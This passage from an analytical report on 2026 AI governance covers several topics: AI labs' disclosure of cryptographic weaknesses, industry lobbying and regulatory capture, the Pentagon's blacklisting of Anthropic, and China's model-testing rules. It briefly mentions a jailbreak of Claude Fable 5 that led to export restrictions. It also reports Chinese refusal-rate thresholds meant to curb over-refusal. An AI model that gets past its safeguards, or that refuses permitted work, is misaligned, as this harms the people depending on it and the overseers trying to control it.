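The White House would not name the participating companies. It also did not explain in its announcement how long the group would keep its findings private, or whether software makers could warn their other customers. These details matter because a list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker. American intelligence agencies might want to use some of the flaws too, since foreign governments often run the same software.

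The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it for spying. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the procedure leans towards secrecy. He recalls the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed passwords and encryption keys across the internet. Bloomberg, relying on two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this. The clearinghouse could avoid most such suspicion by sending every confirmed flaw to the software's maker within a fixed number of days and publishing how often it met the deadline.

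### The cryptography findings

Secrecy had its most public test in December 2026. Encryption on the internet relies largely on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the result. RSA, a common encryption method, depends on that difficulty, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a different hard problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so in 2024 NIST issued "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics.

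Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates.

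The government went public first, on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades, according to Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*. The same day, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined the two developers in supporting the advice. Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected methods.

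There is a good case for warning people before explaining the danger. Adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and replacing encryption takes years. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the head of one security firm said that 95% of the certificates (the files that prove a website's identity) his firm saw among its customers still used a form of RSA, and none were post-quantum. Naming the weak method would have shown attackers where to look while almost everyone was still exposed.

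But the vagueness caused confusion. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to that research, and three days later the companies explained that the government had meant something else. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a private briefing, told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard that one widely used curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers apply even to weaknesses nobody can yet exploit. Bitcoin plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a US official had assured the public that "people don't need to hoard food".

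Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade that brings down important systems. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept quiet so it could exploit them. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could answer the question. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access if they spoke.

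Two rival companies and three agencies give the same account, but they consulted one another about what to disclose, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The companies' conduct will be better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the deadline for upgrading their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and anyone can connect to their websites to see which encryption they offer. Nobody outside the group can yet judge how serious the weaknesses are, or whether officials delayed or softened the warning.

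The companies could let outsiders check more without helping attackers. They could publish a digital fingerprint of their findings, a short code computed from the full text that would later prove they had not altered it. They could also show everything to a few independent cryptographers free to publish a verdict, even if it embarrassed the companies or the government. Anthropic had already tried something similar with its lattice research. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that Anthropic privately showed the work to several cryptographers in November. When Anthropic published the findings, an outside review group concluded that the attack would take more computation than known attacks and posed no practical threat to the standards.

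## How far do AI companies shape the rules?

AI companies meet the officials who write their rules far more often than most of their critics do, but a meeting may change nothing. A company has access when it can put its case to officials, and influence when they decide differently as a result. Capture is influence that the industry has deliberately used to push the rules away from the public interest. Access is well documented, but there is much less evidence of influence and very little proof of capture.

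### Paying for access

American companies must report every quarter their spending on federal lobbying. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the power of money in politics, compiled the figures for six technology companies for April to June 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
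| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Together they spent about $18.7 million in three months, nearly twice CAISI's budget for a whole year. Not all of that went on AI, since the biggest technology companies also lobby on matters such as privacy, trade and digital taxes, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) noted. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted only AI-related work and found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for it in 2025.

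The specialist developers still spend less on lobbying than Meta or Alphabet, but their spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, a record for each, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic spent even more in the second quarter, bringing its six-month total above its spending for all of 2025. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that its lobbyists had met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, and had discussed subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. After the export restrictions of June, the company had urgent business with the Commerce Department that did not necessarily involve weakening any safety rule.

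Fortune (2026) calculated that the six companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. In the second quarter, 31 lobbyists worked for firms that represented at least two of the six.

Lobbying reports are good evidence that a company had access to officials, but almost no evidence of whether it influenced them. Companies list the subjects they raised and the institutions they contacted, but they don't have to disclose what they asked for or how officials responded. A company that spent $1 million lobbying for compulsory audits could file almost the same report as one that spent $1 million lobbying against them.

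### How access becomes influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

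| Channel | Interviews that raised it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 of 17 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies make their case at meetings, dinners and events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund or otherwise shape the research that officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts or select favourable ones |
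| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies sponsor coverage or build close ties with journalists |

One former congressional staffer said that companies like to set the agenda by arguing "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else in the room. The debate then shifts from how much danger the public should accept to how to measure that danger, and groups without engineers have little to contribute.

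Several experts also worried that companies' voluntary policies would set the agenda for regulation. To some extent they did, since California and New York later made the companies' safety frameworks a legal duty. This looks like real influence, but the public probably gained from it, because companies can no longer drop these commitments. To argue otherwise, a critic would have to show that legislators would have chosen stronger rules without the companies' policies.

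Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. The older worry, that companies would use regulation against competitors, came up in only three interviews. One expert thought developers had no interest in doing this yet because they had not found a way to make money from their models, a reason that no longer holds for the leading companies.

Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, although many were uneasy about the industry's influence. They disagreed about what the rules were for, naming 14 goals between them. The table counts the interviews in which interviewees treated a channel as important, and does not measure how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before any state had passed a law like California's and before the recent growth in spending.

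Written comments are easier to check than private meetings because federal agencies publish most of them. Tran and colleagues drew their sample from 13,698 comments that ten agencies received on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings, and used a language model to find the sources that each remaining comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many.

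Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many sources as companies did. They relied more heavily on laws and government documents, so companies may be leaving the most detailed legal arguments to their associations. The study also found that 38 organisations, including universities and advocacy groups as well as companies, made 55% of all citations by organisations to their own work.

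These results are weak evidence about influence, because a short comment from a company that owns a frontier model may affect a rule more than a long one full of references. The researchers could not test this, since many of the requests had not led to a rule. The earlier studies they review had mixed findings. Some found that businesses had a disproportionate effect on final rules, while one study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

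### Safety as a reason not to legislate

A company can also argue that its own safety work makes a law unnecessary or premature. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways a company can use protective technology for this purpose. The first, avoidance, reduces the burden of an existing law. For example, a company that encrypts its customers' messages so that even its own staff cannot read them protects their privacy, and also saves itself the work of answering police requests for the contents.

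AI companies can also affect laws that have not yet been passed. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a strict California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. He argued that the "nascency" of the science of testing models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told American officials in 2023 that governments should concentrate on developing that science. If legislators accept the argument, companies remain free to design their own tests in the meantime, and a later law is likely to build on those tests.

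Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail or that the companies are insincere. They closely read what companies said but did not measure whether it persuaded legislators. Amodei's argument was also partly right, because testing methods were immature. One way to tell an honest objection from an excuse is to see what a company does as the obstacle shrinks. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed compulsory audits in Illinois, which suggests that they had not meant the objection to be permanent. But by then legislators had become more determined, and OpenAI's accidents had made resistance harder.

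SB 1047 is also one of the clearest examples of company influence. Before the final vote in 2024, legislators adopted several amendments that Anthropic had proposed. One prevented the state's attorney general from suing a developer over poor safety practices that had not yet caused serious harm. Anthropic had asked for this change in a public letter, so outsiders could compare the request with the new text. It is harder to tell whether the change hurt the public, because it made the law less able to prevent a disaster but also stopped the state from punishing developers for breaking safety standards that hardly existed yet.

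Newsom vetoed the bill despite the amendments. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wrote that large parts of the industry fought this narrow measure "with all their might". The veto was a victory for the companies that had opposed the bill, but Newsom also had his own reasons to worry about driving away an industry important to California.

### What can news reports measure?

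In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to map corporate influence more broadly. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They concluded that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency.

The researchers drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 that dealt with capture, which seven experts had collected over about ten months of weekly meetings to discuss news about AI regulation. For the other 75, they searched Google News around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. From the 24,629 results, they kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained terms such as "regulat", "antitrust" or the name of a large company, checked the titles by hand, and sampled 75 of the 181 that remained.

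Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. People moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The companies were the same in both samples, so most of the difference probably comes from how people chose the articles.

For the same reason, nobody can use the total of 249 to estimate how often capture happens. Journalists write about conflicts and surprises, so a consultation in which officials ignored a company seldom makes the news, and several articles may describe the same event. Even if all the articles were accurate, nobody has counted the decisions that a company could have influenced but did not.

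The categories are also much broader than capture. They include exaggerating what AI can do, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking existing copyright or privacy law. A company can do all of these without changing any rules. Classifying the articles was also difficult. Two researchers labelled each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then settled their differences by discussion.

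Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or the effects of any mechanism, so their call for emergency action goes well beyond what the articles can support. The list can still help investigators decide where to look, and it shows which arguments recur most often in the coverage. The most common, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles.

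### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act offers better evidence because companies made specific requests and the final text is public. They also had a lot of access to officials. An interviewee in a study by Wei and colleagues said that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry.

Companies tried to widen the act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing-power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Raising the threshold tenfold would have exempted every model between the two limits from the strictest duties without changing those duties. According to Yew and Judge, Google argued in an early consultation that developers should prioritize privacy-protecting technologies, and that this would make it hard to give regulators direct access to training data.

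The best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in Mistral and advised it. He pressed for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the act. Lobbyists also appealed to European governments' desire for strong AI companies of their own. French officials may already have believed in that goal, so it is hard to tell how much Mistral influenced them.

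Companies got only part of what they wanted. The EU AI Act has some exemptions for open-source models but still applies to Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained internal documents and concluded that years of pressure had reduced safety duties and won exemptions for important products. Such documents can establish what companies asked for, but proving influence also requires showing that officials would have kept the stronger wording if nobody had objected.

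Lobbying continued after the act passed. Birhane and colleagues criticise the Commission for adopting the industry's call to "simplify" the act before it was fully in force. In a speech in October 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, openly argued for deregulation. She may have absorbed the companies' outlook, or reached a similar view out of concern for Europe's economy. The speech alone is not enough to tell which, because it would sound the same either way.

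### Election money and state laws

In the United States, AI companies have stood to gain most from federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July.

President Trump took up the cause in December with an executive order against state AI laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and used federal money to pressure states. Birhane and colleagues call it a ban, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

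AI companies and their investors disagree about federal preemption of state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, wants light national rules in place of state ones. OpenAI also wants a single national law. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban and says it would accept preemption only in return for a strong federal standard.

The same division appeared in election spending. In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who would hold back American technology. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues said many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A public threat like this can work before the firm spends anything, because a legislator may drop a bill to avoid becoming a target.

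In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became the leading backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours a national framework over separate state laws. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with commitments of more than $100 million. Brockman contributed as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. Anthropic backed the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and opposes overriding state laws with weak federal ones.

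The opponents of state regulation therefore began with at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave, but the Democratic victories of November 2026 made their goal harder to reach. This doesn't prove that the money was wasted, since voters were weighing many other issues and a committee may still have gained allies in both parties. Counting its winning candidates wouldn't settle the question either, because donors often back people who would have won anyway.

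Anthropic's spending deserves the same scrutiny as its opponents'. The company believes the money will lead to safer rules, and it may be right, but the money also buys goodwill among the legislators who will write those rules.

### Disagreements, defeats and enforcement

AI companies disagree about preemption, so nearly any decision on it will please some of them, and one company getting what it wanted is weak evidence of capture. Agreement between rivals is more revealing, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed New York's softened law. A good place to start looking for capture is in terms that suit all the leading developers and leave most of the discretion to them.

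The industry has also lost some important fights. In 2025 the Senate overwhelmingly rejected preemption, and the EU regulated general-purpose models despite a long campaign against it. California passed its 2025 law after OpenAI had asked for an easier way to comply. In each case legislators were independent enough to act against the wishes of at least some powerful companies, although the final texts were often milder than the first drafts.

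Authorities have also begun to pursue AI companies. By the end of September 2026 the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and in November California sued OpenAI. The investigations may end without charges, and no court has yet ruled on California's claims. Still, an agency controlled by an industry would be unlikely to investigate all of that industry's leading companies at once.

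These cases provide evidence about the bodies that brought them and very little about others. California's attorney general can sue OpenAI while companies help shape a secret federal framework. A hostile agency also doesn't necessarily serve the public, because officials may go after a company for offending someone powerful rather than for breaking the law. Outsiders need to see the evidence to tell which.

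### Applying the three-step proof

Carpenter and Moss's three-step proof of capture begins with a defensible account of the public interest. The experts' 14 goals show how much people disagree about what the public interest is, but a critic can still defend one account of it. She might say that the public needs someone outside the company to check for catastrophic dangers and an authority able to stop an unreasonably dangerous release. By that standard, four cases come closest to capture.

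| Case | Did the rules move towards the industry? | Did companies cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amendments to SB 1047, 2024 | Yes, the attorney general lost a power to act before serious harm | Very probably, since Anthropic had proposed the change |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes, it lost its ban on dangerous releases and most of its maximum penalties | Unknown without the companies' requests to the governor |
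| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Partly, since it made some risks optional and allowed exceptions to outside evaluation | Possible, since developers had separate workshops with the drafters |
| Federal testing framework, 2026 | Unknown, because the text is secret | Unknown, although three companies commented on a draft |

By the critic's standard, the New York and European cases reach the second step, a move away from the public interest, though someone who cared more about uniform laws or quick access to useful models could reasonably disagree. Evidence for the third step, that companies caused the move, is strongest for SB 1047. But it is doubtful that the amendment to that bill left the public worse off, and the bill was vetoed, so the amendment never took effect. The federal framework has not reached even the second step.

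The public evidence shows that the companies had extensive access and some influence, but it doesn't show that any of the four cases meets the full test for capture. This is only a limited defence of the companies, because the meetings that could supply the missing proof mostly took place in private.

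## When does cooperation become state control?

Governments also put pressure on AI companies. A government that lets a developer comment on a draft rule can also cancel the developer's contracts, restrict its exports or warn its customers away. That makes the government's requests hard to treat as suggestions, even if an official calls them voluntary.

### Four signs of state control

State control goes beyond firm regulation or hard bargaining. It has four signs:

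1. The company cannot decline something that no law requires without being punished.
2. The demand rests on an official's discretion, not on a general law that applies to its competitors too.
3. No court or legislature can effectively review the demand.
4. The company has come to need the government's favour or money to stay in business.

Lawful regulation has none of these signs by itself. The EU can fine a developer heavily, but only for breaking rules that legislators adopted in public and that also bind the developer's rivals. The developer can challenge the fine in court.

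Ordinary purchasing has none of them either. If a ministry dislikes a company's terms and buys elsewhere, the company is no worse off than if it had never made an offer, whereas punishment leaves it worse off than a company that never dealt with the government.

A single sign may also be harmless. A shipyard that builds only warships depends on government money, but it can still refuse a contract or sue if the government breaks one. The first two signs indicate improper government pressure, and the last two indicate how hard it will be for the company to resist.

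### How the Anthropic dispute began

The clearest test so far is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The fullest public account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. A Pentagon agency still cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

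In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its limits on Claude's use with permission for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal decisions, and that surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Dario Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

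Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a term for suppliers whose products might endanger national security systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a security risk.

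Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and a much wider ban, which barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

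OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, accepting use for all lawful purposes. Sam Altman said the agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected these principles. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater". Altman's account suggests that the two companies wanted similar limits, but Anthropic wanted them to apply even where the law might allow more. OpenAI's terms left much more of the final decision to the government.

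Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had acted under two laws that require challenges to be filed in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's wider ban and one of the designations. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier by lawful means.

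On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

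In her full ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. The government's written case consisted of a four-page memo by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Pentagon regulations required the risk assessment to come from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

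Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that the company might secretly tamper with a later version. But it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other companies' models, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had ever planned sabotage.

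Her ruling did not cover the second designation, and on 3 September the Pentagon said the label still stood. On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

The result depended largely on the wording of the two laws. The one before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought only its actions mattered.

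Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate subversion or deceit. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software supplier that can cut off customers who do not pay. On the majority's reading, that ordinary feature might make the supplier a risk.

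The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin pointed to Hegseth's complaint of "arrogance" and to Michael's memo, in which he blamed Anthropic's growing hostility "through the press". The appeals court thought the government had acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published articles on AI safety.

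Lin's explanation fits the timing and the language better. If the government only wanted different terms, it had no need to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work. The appeals court's account is more plausible for the narrower decision to remove Claude from military systems, because the Pentagon had demanded the new terms before the dispute became public.

| Government action | Who it affected | Legal position in late November 2026 |
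|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin found it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's wider ban | Any company doing business with the military | Lin found it unlawful, and the government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under the older law | Suppliers to national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors' work for it | Upheld, with Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

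On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They objected that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before making the formal finding that was supposed to justify it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

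The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

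### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The best argument for the Pentagon rests on democratic accountability. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If ten suppliers each banned a different lawful activity, officers would have to remember ten sets of company rules. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, makes a practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over how the military lawfully uses its product.

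Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A commander facing an attack may not have time to call. Anthropic had no technical way to stop the Pentagon from breaking the contract, but a military should not have to plan on breaking its contracts.

In February, the Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But the two sides could still have disagreed about borderline cases, such as how much human involvement is enough, and the contract would have given Anthropic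 a say in resolving them.

Anthropic's best argument is that a lawful use of AI may not be a safe one. The company knew better than its customer how often Claude made mistakes, and an engineer may reasonably refuse to certify a bridge for loads it cannot carry. The law can also lag behind technology. For instance, officials may be allowed to buy separate records of where people go and what they purchase because combining them into a profile of every citizen used to take too much work. AI could do this easily before Congress had considered whether to allow it.

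Anthropic did not insist that the Pentagon keep using Claude, and Hegseth said he had many other suppliers. The Pentagon was entitled to demand "all lawful uses", Anthropic was entitled to turn down the business, and neither choice is state control.

### Changing suppliers and blacklisting one

The government went well beyond changing suppliers. Suppose a factory makes tyres for army trucks and uses Claude to design those tyres and run its payroll. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contract with Anthropic, the factory could have kept using Claude for both. Under the designation that the appeals court upheld, it must stop using Claude to design army tyres. Whether it can still use Claude for payroll is unclear, because the ban covers work done "as part of the performance" of a federal contract, and some contractors may drop Claude completely to be safe. Under Hegseth's wider ban, the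 factory would have had to choose between supplying the army and doing business with Anthropic.

A rule about tools used in military work can protect the military, even if the Pentagon applied it badly here. Banning a tyre company from using Claude for payroll does not protect any weapon and mainly makes other companies afraid to deal with Anthropic, which is why Lin called it a "secondary boycott".

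The wider ban also greatly increased the pressure. Anthropic earned so little from government contracts that it could easily afford to lose them, but the government put far more revenue at risk by threatening its other customers. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns.

The first two signs of state control were present, since the government punished a refusal and its harshest measure had no legal basis. The third was largely absent, because Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. But the appeals court left one in place, and judges who defer heavily to the military offer weaker protection. The fourth sign was absent because Anthropic had enough private customers to hold out. The government attempted state control and mostly failed, at least with this company.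 A smaller developer that depended on defence contractors might have given in before any judge heard its case.

The example may also have discouraged other companies from keeping their limits. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The former officials warned that no developer could keep a promise to build safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Outsiders would hardly notice if a company dropped a limit before negotiations began, because there would be no public dispute.

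### Pressure without a formal order

Testing under the June 2026 executive order is formally voluntary, and no one has shown that the government punished a developer for staying out. Meta had not signed a testing agreement with CAISI by then and apparently faced no penalty. But companies had watched the Anthropic dispute that spring, and they may think refusing carries risks beyond those stated in the order. To show that the scheme was compulsory in practice, a critic would need evidence that a company lost a contract, licence or permit because it declined to take part.

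Later in June, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 to comply with government export restrictions. A jailbreak that raised a real safety concern had prompted the restrictions, so the case is quite different from punishing a company for its contract terms. The case still shows how much power officials have, because in 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but an export restriction would generally be much harder to challenge than the label Hegseth gave Anthropic.

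American officials have also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until US testing is complete. They may want to protect secrets or stop an ally from learning of a dangerous ability before they do. If a company had 45 days before a launch and the Americans used 30 of them, the British would have only 15. The public could also lose information about new models, since UK AISI publishes findings about particular models and CAISI has stopped doing so. The request would be a sign of state control if officials threatened a company that ignored it, but a company might also agree simply to please its own government.

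Ownership would give the government more lasting influence. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants Congress had already approved. About two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

People have also discussed government stakes in AI developers. A small stake without special rights could give taxpayers a share of the profits while giving officials little control. The danger of state control would be greater if the shares came with a veto, or if a company sold them to end a government threat. Even a passive stake creates a conflict of interest, because a government that delayed an unsafe model would reduce the value of its own investment.

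In October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo. One office with clear authority might coordinate agencies whose efforts have often conflicted. It would be more worrying if the same officials could test a company's models, recommend its contracts and decide whether the government favoured it, because the company could then hardly refuse one request without considering how they might use their other powers. Congress could reduce that risk by defining the office's powers in law and requiring it to give written reasons for its demands.

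But Congress may find oversight harder. According to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*, Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work, and to work with it on those requests. The White House may have good reason to check for secrets, but the instruction could also discourage a company from telling legislators about improper pressure, because the officials who applied it might learn of the conversation first.

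### China's filing and testing rules

Since August 2023, China has had national rules for generative AI services offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules ban content that endangers national security, but also require services to uphold "core socialist values". They do not apply to companies that use AI only internally or only for research.

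A 2024 technical document sets out how developers should test their models before filing. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from political subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 900 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

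In form, this is general law, since it applies to every company offering such a service, and some of the duties would be sensible anywhere. In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it can launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, often on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one developer said that the company failed at first without a clear explanation, consulted other companies, guessed at what to change and passed months later.

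That account shows how a general rule can give officials wide discretion. If officials do not explain a failure, a company has to guess what they want, and it may remove more than the law requires. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and a developer that needs approval for its next model has little reason to sue. The state can also influence a company from inside. In 2021 a state-linked investor bought 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to appoint a director.

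| Sign of state control | The ban on Anthropic | The June 2026 testing scheme | China's filing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for refusing what no law requires | Yes | No proven case | Likely where officials want more than the written rules |
| Demand rests on discretion | Largely | Partly, since the NSA chooses the models but developers decide whether to take part | Partly, since the rules are general but vague |
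| No effective review | No, although one court deferred heavily | Unclear, because the detailed rules are secret | Largely |
| Company needs official favour | Not in Anthropic's case | Possibly, for exports and data centres | Yes, to launch at home |

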